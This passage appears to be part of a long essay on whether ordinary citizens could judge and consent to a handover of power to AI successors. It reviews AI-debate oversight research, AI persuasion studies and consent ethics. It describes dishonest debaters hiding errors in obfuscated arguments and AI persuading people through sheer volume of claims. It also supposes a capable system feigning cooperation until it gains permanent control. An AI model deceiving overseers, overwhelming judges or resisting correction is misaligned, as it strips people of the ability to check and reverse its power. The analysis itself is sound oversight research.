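Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that when human debaters tried debate in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and had no solution to it.

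*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives testing for primes as an example. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She divides its possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick mathematical test shows Bob that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. But the test does not reveal the factors, so he cannot say which claim is false. Alice may not know either. A judge who does not understand Bob's test hears only that he insists there is a mistake but cannot say where it is.

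The judge has no good general rule for such cases. If she believes every critic who says there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest critic can defeat any long argument, even a sound one. If she accepts an argument until somebody finds the mistake, she will accept unsound arguments too. A minority on the council could easily be in Bob's position. Its members might have strong grounds for thinking succession would go badly but be unable to name the false step in the majority's argument. Citizens would see the majority answer every specific challenge.

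*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses this problem by having Bob estimate how likely each claim is to be true, instead of requiring him to find the false one. He might give each of the ten ranges a 90 percent chance of containing no factor. Alice cannot show that any of these estimates is wrong unless she knows where the factors are, and a conclusion that needs all ten claims to be true is poorly supported if each is only 90 percent likely. This method suits arguments that can tolerate a little doubt about each step. It would not suit the billion-step argument, which would almost certainly contain an error even if each step independently had only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

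### How well judges do in practice

Early experiments gave the judges an easier task. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The judges saw each question and two possible answers, but not the story. Two AI debaters, who could read and quote from the story, argued for different answers, and software marked which quotations were genuine. In a comparison condition, one AI adviser argued for a single answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the adviser.

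In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, people answering questions about a text they could not see chose correctly 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent with one AI adviser and 88 percent after a debate between AIs. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when the single adviser was. A council of enhanced reasoners that presents only one position is more like the single adviser. However, the judges could have answered the questions by reading the text, so the experiment tested how well they judge without access to information, not how well they judge arguments they cannot understand.

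Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a situation closer to the citizens'. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. They recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of an AI model then each argued for one statement in a pair, with no hidden text to quote from.

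| Judges | Accuracy before and after one adviser | Accuracy before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, Khan and colleagues | 60% to 78% | 60% to 88% |
| AI models, Khan and colleagues | 48% to 54% | 48% to 76% |
| People, Carro and colleagues | 51% to 49% | 41% to 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | 84% to 77% | 85% to 79% |

People improved after a debate and not after hearing one adviser, but their 58 percent accuracy after a debate was only eight points better than chance. The debate group also started ten points lower than the adviser group, which left it more room to improve. If citizens judged handover plans this well, their vote would depend a little on whether a plan was good, so it would be slightly more than a formality. They could do better by acting only on judgements they felt sure of. After a debate, judgements made with confidence of 85 or more out of 100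 were right 75 percent of the time, but they were little more than a quarter of all the judgements. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hard because the subjects were unfamiliar, not because they needed long chains of reasoning, and that no outside experts had verified the statements.

The AI judges in the same experiments did worse, even though many of them knew much more at the start. Debate raised the accuracy of one strong model, GPT-5.2, from 85 to 90 percent, but lowered that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72 to 48 percent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats a suggestion by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell that debate may help only judges above some minimum level of ability. If so, debate could lead citizens into error when the gap between them and the council is wide enough.

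In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a weak judge. They had strong AI models write computer code or solve logic puzzles, and weaker models decide whether the answers were right. In some runs, a critic could also agree or disagree with each answer. The critic improved the judges' performance in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping them from accepting wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. It helped when both the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said instead of treating it as one more opinion. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

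In the referendum, a dissenting council member can help citizens judge an argument by pointing to a specific error they can check. If the member says only "I have studied the argument and it fails," citizens have to take the member's word for it. They can check the plan themselves if the member says "the argument assumes that no child will be born after the handover, and page 12 of the plan contradicts that."

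The format of the discussion also matters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared ordinary debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers worked through their disagreements step by step. The weakest AI judges were 6.3 percent more accurate with that procedure, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate. Weak judges may find it easier to check an agreed account than to choose between two skilful opponents, but the agreement is useful only if the advisers judge independently.

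### When the presentation decides

Goldman warned that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge, and judges do respond to how an argument sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI systems debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. They rewrote one side's speeches to include logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon, extra length or heavy emphasis on facts introduced early. The rewriting helped the true side in some debates and the false side in others. Across 369 human judges, it moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it. Only 30 percent of the judges could identify that side afterwards.

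The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept only speeches that had already changed the verdict of at least one AI model. Their judges were right 63 percent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. That gap is hard to interpret because the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the first two may have been easier to solve. Still, a referendum would be safer if half the voters received the case for succession first and half second.

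Judges who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their decisions were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. Attention to evidence may have improved their judgment, or better judges may pay more attention to evidence.

People may not become more careful when an AI adviser is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions about which an AI model had little confidence. One form of help from the model raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions it had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly, a gain small enough to be chance. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports user studies of a new interface that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI system had made. The interface helped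 people find the system's errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. A citizen's feeling that she has understood the council's summary is therefore weak evidence that she has judged it well.

### What makes an argument persuasive

In all these experiments the judge was trying to pick the correct answer, whereas persuasion studies measure how far a conversation changes people's opinions on questions that may have no agreed answer. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that AI systems persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of factual information. Tailoring the message to the listener or using a larger model mattered less. They also found that methods which made the systems more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

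Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. A conversation with an elite debater moved people 8.3 points further towards the policy than a chat about something else did. A conversation with an AI system moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also did better than professional canvassers at changing opinions and at raising money for Save the Children.

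The AI systems' advantage came from the amount they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the same debaters after extra coaching. Unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and restricted AI made about 12. The number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims.

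The listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of a speaker's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether listeners thought the speaker had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. No opponent challenged the claims in these conversations, so voters might judge claims better in a referendum debate. But each side in such a debate would have a reason to make more claims than voters could check.

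These results suggest limiting the length and speed of emulated minds' messages to voters. This would be more practical than making the minds run at human speed, because anyone can count the words sent to voters, while outsiders cannot easily tell how long an emulated mind has been thinking. The limit would prevent council members from overwhelming people with volume, the one advantage that the experiments have shown how to remove, though members could still choose their few words extremely well.

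Time may also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. A year without campaigning before the vote would let much of the persuasion wear off, though people would also forget good arguments they had heard.

### Translating a stronger mind's ideas

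Citizens might learn to follow more of the enhanced reasoners' arguments. AlphaZero, an AI system that learned chess solely by playing against itself, became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for chess concepts that people did not already use, then gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated them. After studying AlphaZero's moves, the grandmasters became better at solving positions of the same kind. The researchers concluded that this knowledge went beyond what people knew but was "ultimately not beyond human grasp".

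A stronger mind's ideas can therefore seem incomprehensible only because nobody has taught them yet, which is encouraging for a society with thousands of years to spend on teaching. But four grandmasters are a very small and unusual group, and an average club player might have learned nothing from the same positions. The researchers also focused on concepts they expected to be teachable, so the study does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge could never be taught. And people who misunderstood a concept about the value of human self-government might never find out, because they might have no equivalent of the lost games that alert a chess player to a misunderstanding.

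### Proofs that nobody has to follow

In mathematics, people can sometimes rely on an argument without having it translated into terms they can follow. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones under fixed rules. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs written for Lean, a widely used proof assistant, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician can rely on the theorem without understanding why it is true or trusting the model that wrote the proof.

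An unenhanced citizen does have to trust the program that checks the council's proofs. But that program can be short, and unenhanced people could write and examine it themselves, perhaps long before anyone became enhanced. The council's intelligence would then give it no advantage, because a valid proof must obey the same rules however clever its author is.

People still have to read the theorem because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a formal statement may not match the informal claim it is supposed to express. Suppose the council proves that every human will be safe after the handover, but defines "safe" as nobody dying before the age of 80. The proof could be perfect even if everyone would be kept in prison. Citizens could catch this by reading one line, but a definition of "consciousness" or "a good life" might take up hundreds of pages.

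Nobody has a comparable checker for judgements of value. Zhang and colleagues limit their method to statements that are definitely true or false and that some procedure could decide. If people agreed on how much weight to give happiness, freedom and the survival of humanity, a program could check the council's arithmetic, but it could not determine what the weights should be. Even if such questions have true answers, as some philosophers think, people would still need a way to test a proposed answer.

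### Groups of ordinary judges

Citizens could judge the council's argument as a group. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each were right 58 percent of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority of a large group would almost certainly be right. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if they have all read the same debate. In the human experiments by Carro and colleagues, small groups that gave more weight to confident votes were right 65 percent of the time after a debate, up from 46 percent before it. These groups were more accurate than a single judge, but still often wrong.

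In another condition, two to four people discussed the debate for up to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63 percent before the discussion and 62 percent after it. Among AI judges, discussion could do harm when all the judges were copies of one model. In those panels, judges who were right but in the minority gave way more often than judges who were wrong and in the minority. The reverse was true in panels of different models. If unenhanced citizens all think alike about succession, or all get their information from one summary, discussion may likewise make them more unanimous without making them more accurate.

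Governments have given citizens much longer than ten minutes to discuss a question. In 2017 South Korea asked a panel of 471 people, selected to resemble the population, whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. The panel studied material from both sides for about a month and met for three days. At first 37 percent wanted to finish the reactors, 28 percent wanted to stop and 36 percent were undecided. At the end, 59.5 percent chose to finish them and 40.5 percent to stop. Yet 53 percent also said that the country should reduce its use of nuclear power. Many members had evidently judged these two reactors separately from nuclear energy in general.

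Researchers can check a verdict on a detective story against a known answer, but they have no such answer for the Korean panel's decision. The panel shows that ordinary people will work through technical material and change their minds, but not that they end up closer to the truth. It also drew on independent engineers and economists on both sides, who could understand one another's evidence. A panel on succession would need enhanced reasoners in that role.

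### What citizens could check

The council's case for succession would probably combine several kinds of claim, and the evidence supports different methods for each.

| Part of the case | How unenhanced citizens could check it | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and formal proofs | Run a simple checking program, or have opponents narrow a dispute to one step | Definitions that do not mean what people expect |
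| Records of how AI systems behaved in trials | Hear opposing advisers quote from documents that citizens can verify | Records that leave out important events |
| Claims about what ordinary people want and how they live | Compare them with their own experience | Ways in which people might change |
| Long informal arguments, for example about machine consciousness | Hear debates between independent enhanced reasoners | An error that no one can locate |
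| The claim that nothing important has been left out | Invite objections and reward those who find omissions | Anything that only the council could think of |
| The weight to give to different values | Judge for themselves | Considerations that they cannot understand |

A checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it cannot find a missing premise. Dissenting council members can help find one, provided they are independent and can explain the omission in terms citizens understand. Citizens could therefore check much of the case, but probably not the parts people would disagree about most.

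The claims citizens cannot check limit how confident they can be in the whole case. Suppose a case depends on five independent claims, and a citizen thinks each is 70 percent likely to be true. The case then has about a 17 percent chance of being sound. If she checks three claims and becomes 99 percent confident in each, the chance rises to about 48 percent. Even certainty about those three would raise it only to 49 percent, because the other two remain at 70 percent each. To go further, she would have to trust the council about the claims she cannot check, or ask it for a case that does not need them.

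## Whether a people can consent to being succeeded

Patients agree to surgery based on claims they cannot check, and under the right conditions their agreement makes the operation permissible. If a patient can consent without following the surgeon's reasoning, perhaps citizens can consent to AI succession without following the council's reasoning.

### What a patient has to understand

Medical ethicists usually name four conditions of valid consent. The doctor must disclose the relevant facts, and the patient must understand them, agree voluntarily, and be competent to decide.

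In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court considered which facts are relevant to a patient's consent. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth in 1999. Diabetic mothers run a 9 to 10 percent risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, partly because she expected women who knew of it to ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he suffered severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in their position would think significant, and about reasonable alternatives. It added that bombarding a patient with technical information she cannot grasp does not fulfil this duty.

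By this standard, a patient needs to know what the surgeon will do, what might go wrong and what else she could choose, but not the biochemistry of the anaesthetic. Similarly, an unenhanced citizen can understand that humans would permanently stop controlling civilization, that the successors might turn out badly and that humanity could wait instead. The citizen could therefore consent to succession without following the council's full argument.

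A surgeon can usually tell a patient what happened to earlier patients, but no civilization has handed itself over to successors before. The closest medical comparison is the first human trial of a drug, where volunteers can consent to unknown risks if the researchers tell them that the risks are unknown. If the council claims to know the risks of succession through reasoning that only enhanced people can follow, it would have to disclose that nobody else can confirm its estimate, since most voters would consider that important.

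Consent also covers only what people understand they are accepting. Suppose the successors would gradually merge human minds, and the council's summary calls this "closer community". A "yes" vote would not permit the merging, just as a patient who signs a form for "a procedure on the foot" has not agreed to an amputation. If ordinary language has no words for part of the plan, citizens cannot consent to that part.

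Competence is less of an obstacle. In *Re C* (1994), a man with paranoid schizophrenia refused to have his gangrenous leg amputated below the knee, though his surgeon put his chance of surviving without the operation at about 15 percent. An English court upheld his refusal because he could take in the relevant information, believe it and weigh it. Most adults could do the same with the main facts about succession, even if the council reasons far better than they do.

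*The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are not ready to build powerful AI because they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and do not realise how bad they are. If so, a vote for succession is more suspect than a vote against it, because voters need more competence to make a choice they cannot undo.

Patients may also decline the information and let the doctor decide. A patient who does this gives up only her own claim to be informed, whereas a voter who lets the council decide helps impose its plan on neighbours who wanted to understand it.

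### Consent that nobody gave

Suppose the citizens vote no, and the council replies that they would have agreed if they could have followed its argument. The council is appealing to hypothetical consent, which is what people would accept under conditions that do not hold.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagines that he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value, but learns on Tuesday that it is worth much more. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not oblige him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. A hypothetical agreement may draw attention to good reasons for a plan, but it adds nothing to those reasons. This leaves the council with only its claim to be right, which does not entitle it to rule.

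Doctors rely on something like hypothetical consent when they operate on an unconscious accident victim. They are allowed to because she cannot answer and would die if they waited. If she wakes up and refuses, they have to stop. The citizens in the example are awake, have answered, and can safely wait. For the same reason, Estlund's normative consent, which disregards a refusal that is morally wrong, is of little help to the council.

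David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in 2006 and found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' treatment preferences correctly 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better. Enhanced reasoners might predict people's wishes far more accurately, but even officials who could forecast every vote perfectly would have no right to fill in people's ballots.

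### The people we would become

The council might reply that a citizen's enhanced self would have her memories and care about many of the same things, so perhaps that self's agreement counts as hers.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes having an AI system act on people's idealized wishes. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this serves Fred better by giving him box B. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain to a person why her extrapolated self wants something. Fred's distance is tiny because he will agree as soon as he looks inside the box. If no explanation could bring unenhanced citizens to see why they would favour succession, their distance is as large as possible.

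Yudkowsky offered this as a way to give an AI system goals, not as a theory of consent. His proposal also somewhat favours refusal, since he wanted it to be easier to block an action than to start one. He required more agreement the more narrowly an action would steer humanity's future, and permanent AI rule would steer it very narrowly, so it would need a high level of agreement.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that people cannot forever aim to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and that they have to create themselves, often here and now. He is criticizing idealizing subjectivism, the view that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. He had treated this view as roughly his best guess about the nature of value, but he raises three problems for it, which he calls circularity, indeterminacy and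 passivity. All three bear on the council's claim.

Defining a citizen's ideal self is circular because someone has to decide which changes would make her ideal. If she decides now, her uninformed opinions shape the result. If her idealized self decides, she must already know which of her possible selves is the ideal one. A council deciding for her could choose changes that lead her to its own conclusion.

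To illustrate the indeterminacy, suppose a computer models a citizen's development a thousand times, varying only the order in which she learns things. She ends up supporting succession in 600 runs and opposing it in 400. All thousand versions know more than she does and have an equal claim to speak for her. Support from a majority of them would not amount to her consent.

Passivity is the most important problem for a vote. Someone who waits to hear what her better self would value treats her own values as facts for other people to discover. On Carlsmith's view, she may give weight to a forecast of those values, but she decides how much. Citizens could therefore vote to follow a forecast of what their enhanced selves would want. Their actual vote would then authorise the decision, and they would need to know what they were risking.

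### Voting for the losers and the unborn

If 6 million out of 10 million people agree to an operation, surgeons may operate only on those 6 million. But a majority that approves succession changes the lives of everyone, including those who voted no.

Majorities sometimes decide medical matters for everyone. When a town votes to add fluoride to its water, the people who voted no get it too. They have not consented, but they can buy bottled water and campaign to reverse the decision, and the vote is acceptable partly because they keep these options.

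*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* applies a stricter standard to AI development today. It argues that anyone who gambles on something that could destroy the world risks the lives of people who never agreed to it, and that a good outcome would not change this. Taken literally, a ban on imposing risk without consent would stop aircraft from flying over houses. But most such risks are small and the law can compensate the victims, whereas after a disastrous handover nobody would be left with the power to compensate anyone.

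Newfoundland shows what a people can give up by voting. It was a self-governing dominion close to bankruptcy when its legislature voted in 1933 to suspend self-government, and a commission appointed by Britain ruled it from 1934. In 1948 its people chose in a referendum to join Canada, by 52.3 percent to 47.7. Those who voted against joining lost the chance to regain their own country, but they could still vote in Canadian elections, sue in Canadian courts and argue for leaving. AI successors would have to offer people who voted against succession something comparable, such as a territory of their own, and those people would then depend on the successors to leave it alone.

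People not yet born cannot vote. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He used mortality tables to calculate that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within about nineteen years, and concluded that no generation's laws should bind for longer than that. A permanent handover of power would bind every later generation to a decision made by the first.

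Parents consent on behalf of their children, but within limits. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a child has a right to an open future, so parents should not close off choices that she could make for herself as an adult. If the living owe their descendants something similar, they should let their descendants decide about succession. But each generation could pass the decision on forever, and waiting is also a choice made without the descendants' consent.

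Derek Parfit's non-identity problem is a further complication. A handover would change who meets whom and when they have children, so different people would be born. Someone born under AI rule would not have existed otherwise, and if her life is worth living, she can hardly say that the vote for it left her worse off. She could still object to having rulers she cannot challenge. Someone born under an absolute monarch could make the same objection, even though he would not have existed if history had gone differently.

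### A permanent yes

Consent to something irreversible can be valid, as when a woman gives her brother a kidney. But she can sue the surgeon if he lied to her and warn others if she regrets the donation. After succession, people who discovered that the council had misled them could appeal only to the successors.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract to sell oneself into slavery. He thought we respect people's choices for the sake of their freedom, and that freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free". Whether his objection applies to succession depends on the terms. People who kept their homes, work and personal liberties under AI rule would not be slaves. But if they could never change anything about how their successors treated them, Mill's objection would come close to applying.

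The fiduciary theory of authority does not rely on consent, but it faces the same difficulty. It holds that a ruler's authority comes from a duty to act in people's interest, much as a trustee acts for a child. Rost considers this the theory most favorable to an artificial governor, since it does not require that people choose their trustee. But people must still be able to judge how well the arrangement serves them and to revoke it.

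Permanence also gives supporters an advantage, because they need to win only one vote and opponents have to win them all. If each generation votes on a bad plan and has a 10 percent chance of approving it, the chance that at least one of twenty generations approves it is about 88 percent.

### Demands for public consent today

People already argue that AI companies need the public's permission. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that companies could build such systems safely and controllably. According to Rost, more than 133,000 people have signed the statement.

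The statement's two conditions, that superintelligence be safe and that the public want it, work somewhat like the rules for a new medicine, which regulators must find safe before any patient can accept or refuse it. The statement does not specify how many people must agree, in which countries, or after how much explanation.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's co-founder, makes consent central to his case against building superintelligence. In Hardin's (2026) press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, he complains that nobody developing these systems has asked humanity whether this is acceptable, and adds, "We did". Rost cites him as arguing that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent is an impermissible imposition. Aguirre thinks people could not control such a system, so governments would lose power along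 with their citizens. He also favors waiting, because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits later, while rushing might forfeit them all.

The evidence that the institute asked humanity is a poll of Americans. Hardin reports that 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5 percent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concludes that 95 percent do not want a race to superintelligence, which seems to count everyone outside the 5 percent as an opponent. The poll is good evidence that the public has not consented, but much weaker evidence of what people would decide after a long debate.

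Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked people whether they wanted chatbots. The companies could answer that hundreds of millions of people have chosen to use chatbots, but someone who asks one for a recipe has agreed only to use a service, not to anything that might later replace her.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the statement with Tegmark in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. He fears that any legal definition of superintelligence would also ban useful systems, such as one that solved the open problems of mathematics. He also argues that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a ban, he says, only an officially approved group could do that, and it would hold a dangerous monopoly. Tegmark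 answers that the law need not define superintelligence, because regulators could name the harms society will not accept and require companies to show independent experts that their systems will not cause them.

Tegmark answers the problem of definition fairly well. Ball's point about testing is harder to answer, and it affects consent as well as safety. If people can learn the risks only after someone has built part of the system, nobody can fully inform them before construction starts. Drug trials handle this by starting with a few volunteers and small doses, but the risks of a superintelligence would not be limited to volunteers.

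*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger thezvi, defends the statement as a way for people to learn how many others share their opposition before anyone has a detailed policy. A reader of the post asks whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, ever met the statement's two conditions, broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Probably few did. But people could choose whether to buy a phone, and most of the public came to accept phones by trying one, which isn't possible with a permanent loss of control.

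### The cost of waiting

Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, doubts that people could wait for centuries without doing harm. If he is right, a "no" vote is less safe than it looks in the example, where humanity can go on thinking and vote again. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his reasons at length. He argues that many small choices by many people add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes would require coordination so strong and intrusive that he would call it a world government. People would grow used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could then prolong it forever.

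If Hanson is right, a refusal could become as permanent as a handover, though nobody would have voted for that. In the discussion that follows his excerpts, one defender answers that the reflection could allow changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only irreversible ones. Another participant objects that whether a change can be reversed depends on how much people will give up to reverse it, and that if they will give up anything, almost nothing except extinction is irreversible. The objection is fair, but people who regret a static society would still be there to change it, while people who regret a handover might have no power to act.

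Stocker warns in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that humanity may have to make irreversible decisions just to become safe enough to reflect. The EA Forum lists cognitive enhancement and global governance among these decisions. The council is an example, because by the time citizens vote on succession, their society has already created minds it cannot decently get rid of. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress could weaken people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. A long wait might then leave voters worse at deciding.

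Delaying succession could also lead to more deaths. If people still lived for about 100 years and only AI successors could stop ageing, about 100 million people in a population of 10 billion would die in each year of delay. MacAskill considers even a long delay negligible, but it would not be negligible to the people who died during it. But by refusing succession, people would give up only what successors alone could provide. If AI systems under human control could find the same treatments, citizens could refuse the handover and still get them.

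### Vetoes and larger majorities

Unenhanced citizens would have a secure power to refuse if the government counted their votes separately and went ahead only with a majority among them. This veto would help meet the condition of voluntariness but not that of understanding, and the council could still persuade a majority to agree. The veto would also give more power to fewer people as enhancement spread. If all but 1,000 of 10 million citizens accepted treatment, 501 people could block everyone else, which is the outcome Hanson fears.

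In the Polish parliament of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, any deputy could end a session and veto everything it had passed, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do so. The British House of Lords can delay most bills by about a year but cannot stop them. If the unenhanced could delay succession for thirty years at a time, a mistaken refusal would postpone its benefits by thirty years, and in the ageing example 3 billion people would die as a result. If they could not renew the delay, the council could get its way by waiting.

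A supermajority rule, such as a two-thirds requirement, reduces the number of people who have to live with a decision they opposed. It can also compensate for one-sided persuasion. Suppose 58 percent of voters would support a good plan and 42 percent a bad one, and the council's campaign raises support for both by the same amount.

| Points the campaign adds | Support for good and bad plans | A simple majority passes | A two-thirds rule passes |
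|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% and 42% | Good plans only | Neither |
| 15 | 73% and 57% | Both | Good plans only |
| 30 | 88% and 72% | Both | Both |

The right threshold therefore depends on how persuasive the council is. Citizens might learn this from votes on smaller questions. If they overestimate the council's persuasiveness, they will refuse every good plan for as long as the rule lasts.

Repeated votes would be harder for one campaign to sway. If three generations in a row had to approve, the chance of a bad plan passing within twenty generations would fall from about 88 percent to under 2 percent, provided each generation judged independently. A good plan with a 90 percent chance of approval in each generation would pass at the first attempt about 73 percent of the time, roughly sixty years later than under a single vote. The rule would also give some of the unborn a say, though not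 those born after the third vote.

### Advocates, explanations and delegates

A government that wanted full disclosure could pay enhanced reasoners to argue each side. Ireland's Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that the government may not spend public money on campaigning for one side of a referendum, and a publicly funded council could face the same restriction. Advocates would help most if opponents of succession were as able as its supporters and believed their own arguments. If every enhanced reasoner honestly favoured succession, a hired opponent might offer doubts that she knew to be weak. Voters have only a modest ability to tell which side of a debate is right, so a gifted opponent could also defeat a sound plan for succession. The mistake would last only until the next vote, when the plan's supporters could answer her.

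Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests deploying superintelligent advisers widely as one way to maintain democratic checks and balances. A citizen with her own adviser could ask about the risks that mattered to her, as Montgomery might have done if she had known what to ask. But if one company or the council supplied all the advisers, they might all leave out the same risk.

Requiring the council to explain the plan in ordinary terms would help citizens understand it. Doctors sometimes check an explanation by asking the patient to repeat it in their own words. The government could do the same with 1,000 citizens chosen by lot. If fewer than 800 could state the main risks and alternatives, the council would have to write a better explanation before the vote. Citizens who failed could still vote, because the test would measure the explanation. But the council might coach people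 in the expected answers, and citizens who could list the risks might still misjudge how likely they were.

This duty would also rule out any plan whose merits nobody could explain in ordinary language. Rost points out that a superior mind would lose its advantage if it could reason only in ways that people understand. The council could still reason as it liked, but it could propose only the plans whose merits it could explain. Humanity would therefore miss the best future if reaching it required a plan the council couldn't explain.

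Citizens could also send enhanced delegates to examine the plan, which voters could not fully understand themselves, under a written mandate. The mandate might, for instance, require them to reject any handover that lets the successors alter people's minds without permission. Like medical surrogates, the delegates might misjudge what the people they represent would want, and enhancement might change their own values. A strict mandate would limit these risks but could force them to reject a plan that voters would have welcomed. The safest arrangement would let delegates reject a plan on their own but require voters to confirm any approval. A mistaken rejection would then lead only to another round of negotiation, as long as voters could change the mandate.

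### Reversible stages

Citizens might instead hand over one function at a time, each for a fixed term, and take it back unless they voted to renew. AI systems could run the hospitals for twenty years while people kept control of the courts and the power stations. Citizens would understand the later stages better because they had lived through the earlier ones, and they could withdraw their consent. A mistaken refusal would do less harm, since people would already have the benefits of the stages they had accepted.

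The plan fails if people lose the ability to take a function back. Rost notes that arrangements for ending emergency powers have tended to be weaker than those for granting them. He recommends rigid constitutional limits, crisis rules written in advance, and independent judges of where a mandate ends. People would also have to stay in practice. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars, years after dropping them, partly because satellite navigation might fail. Human doctors could similarly run every hospital for one month a year, though this would do patients some harm if the doctors were worse at it than the machines.

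No rule or drill can guarantee that a much more capable system will give power back. Rost says it would have to accept correction willingly, operate under technical limits it could not escape, or be unable to resist. Nobody has shown how to secure either of the first two in such a system, and the third contradicts the assumption that it is so capable. A successful withdrawal from an early stage would be encouraging, but a system that sought permanent control might cooperate until it had gained that control.

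As long as people really can take back everything they have handed over to AI, they keep ultimate control of civilization, and AI succession has not happened. Succession happens only when they give up that power, so they cannot learn what it would be like from any reversible stage.
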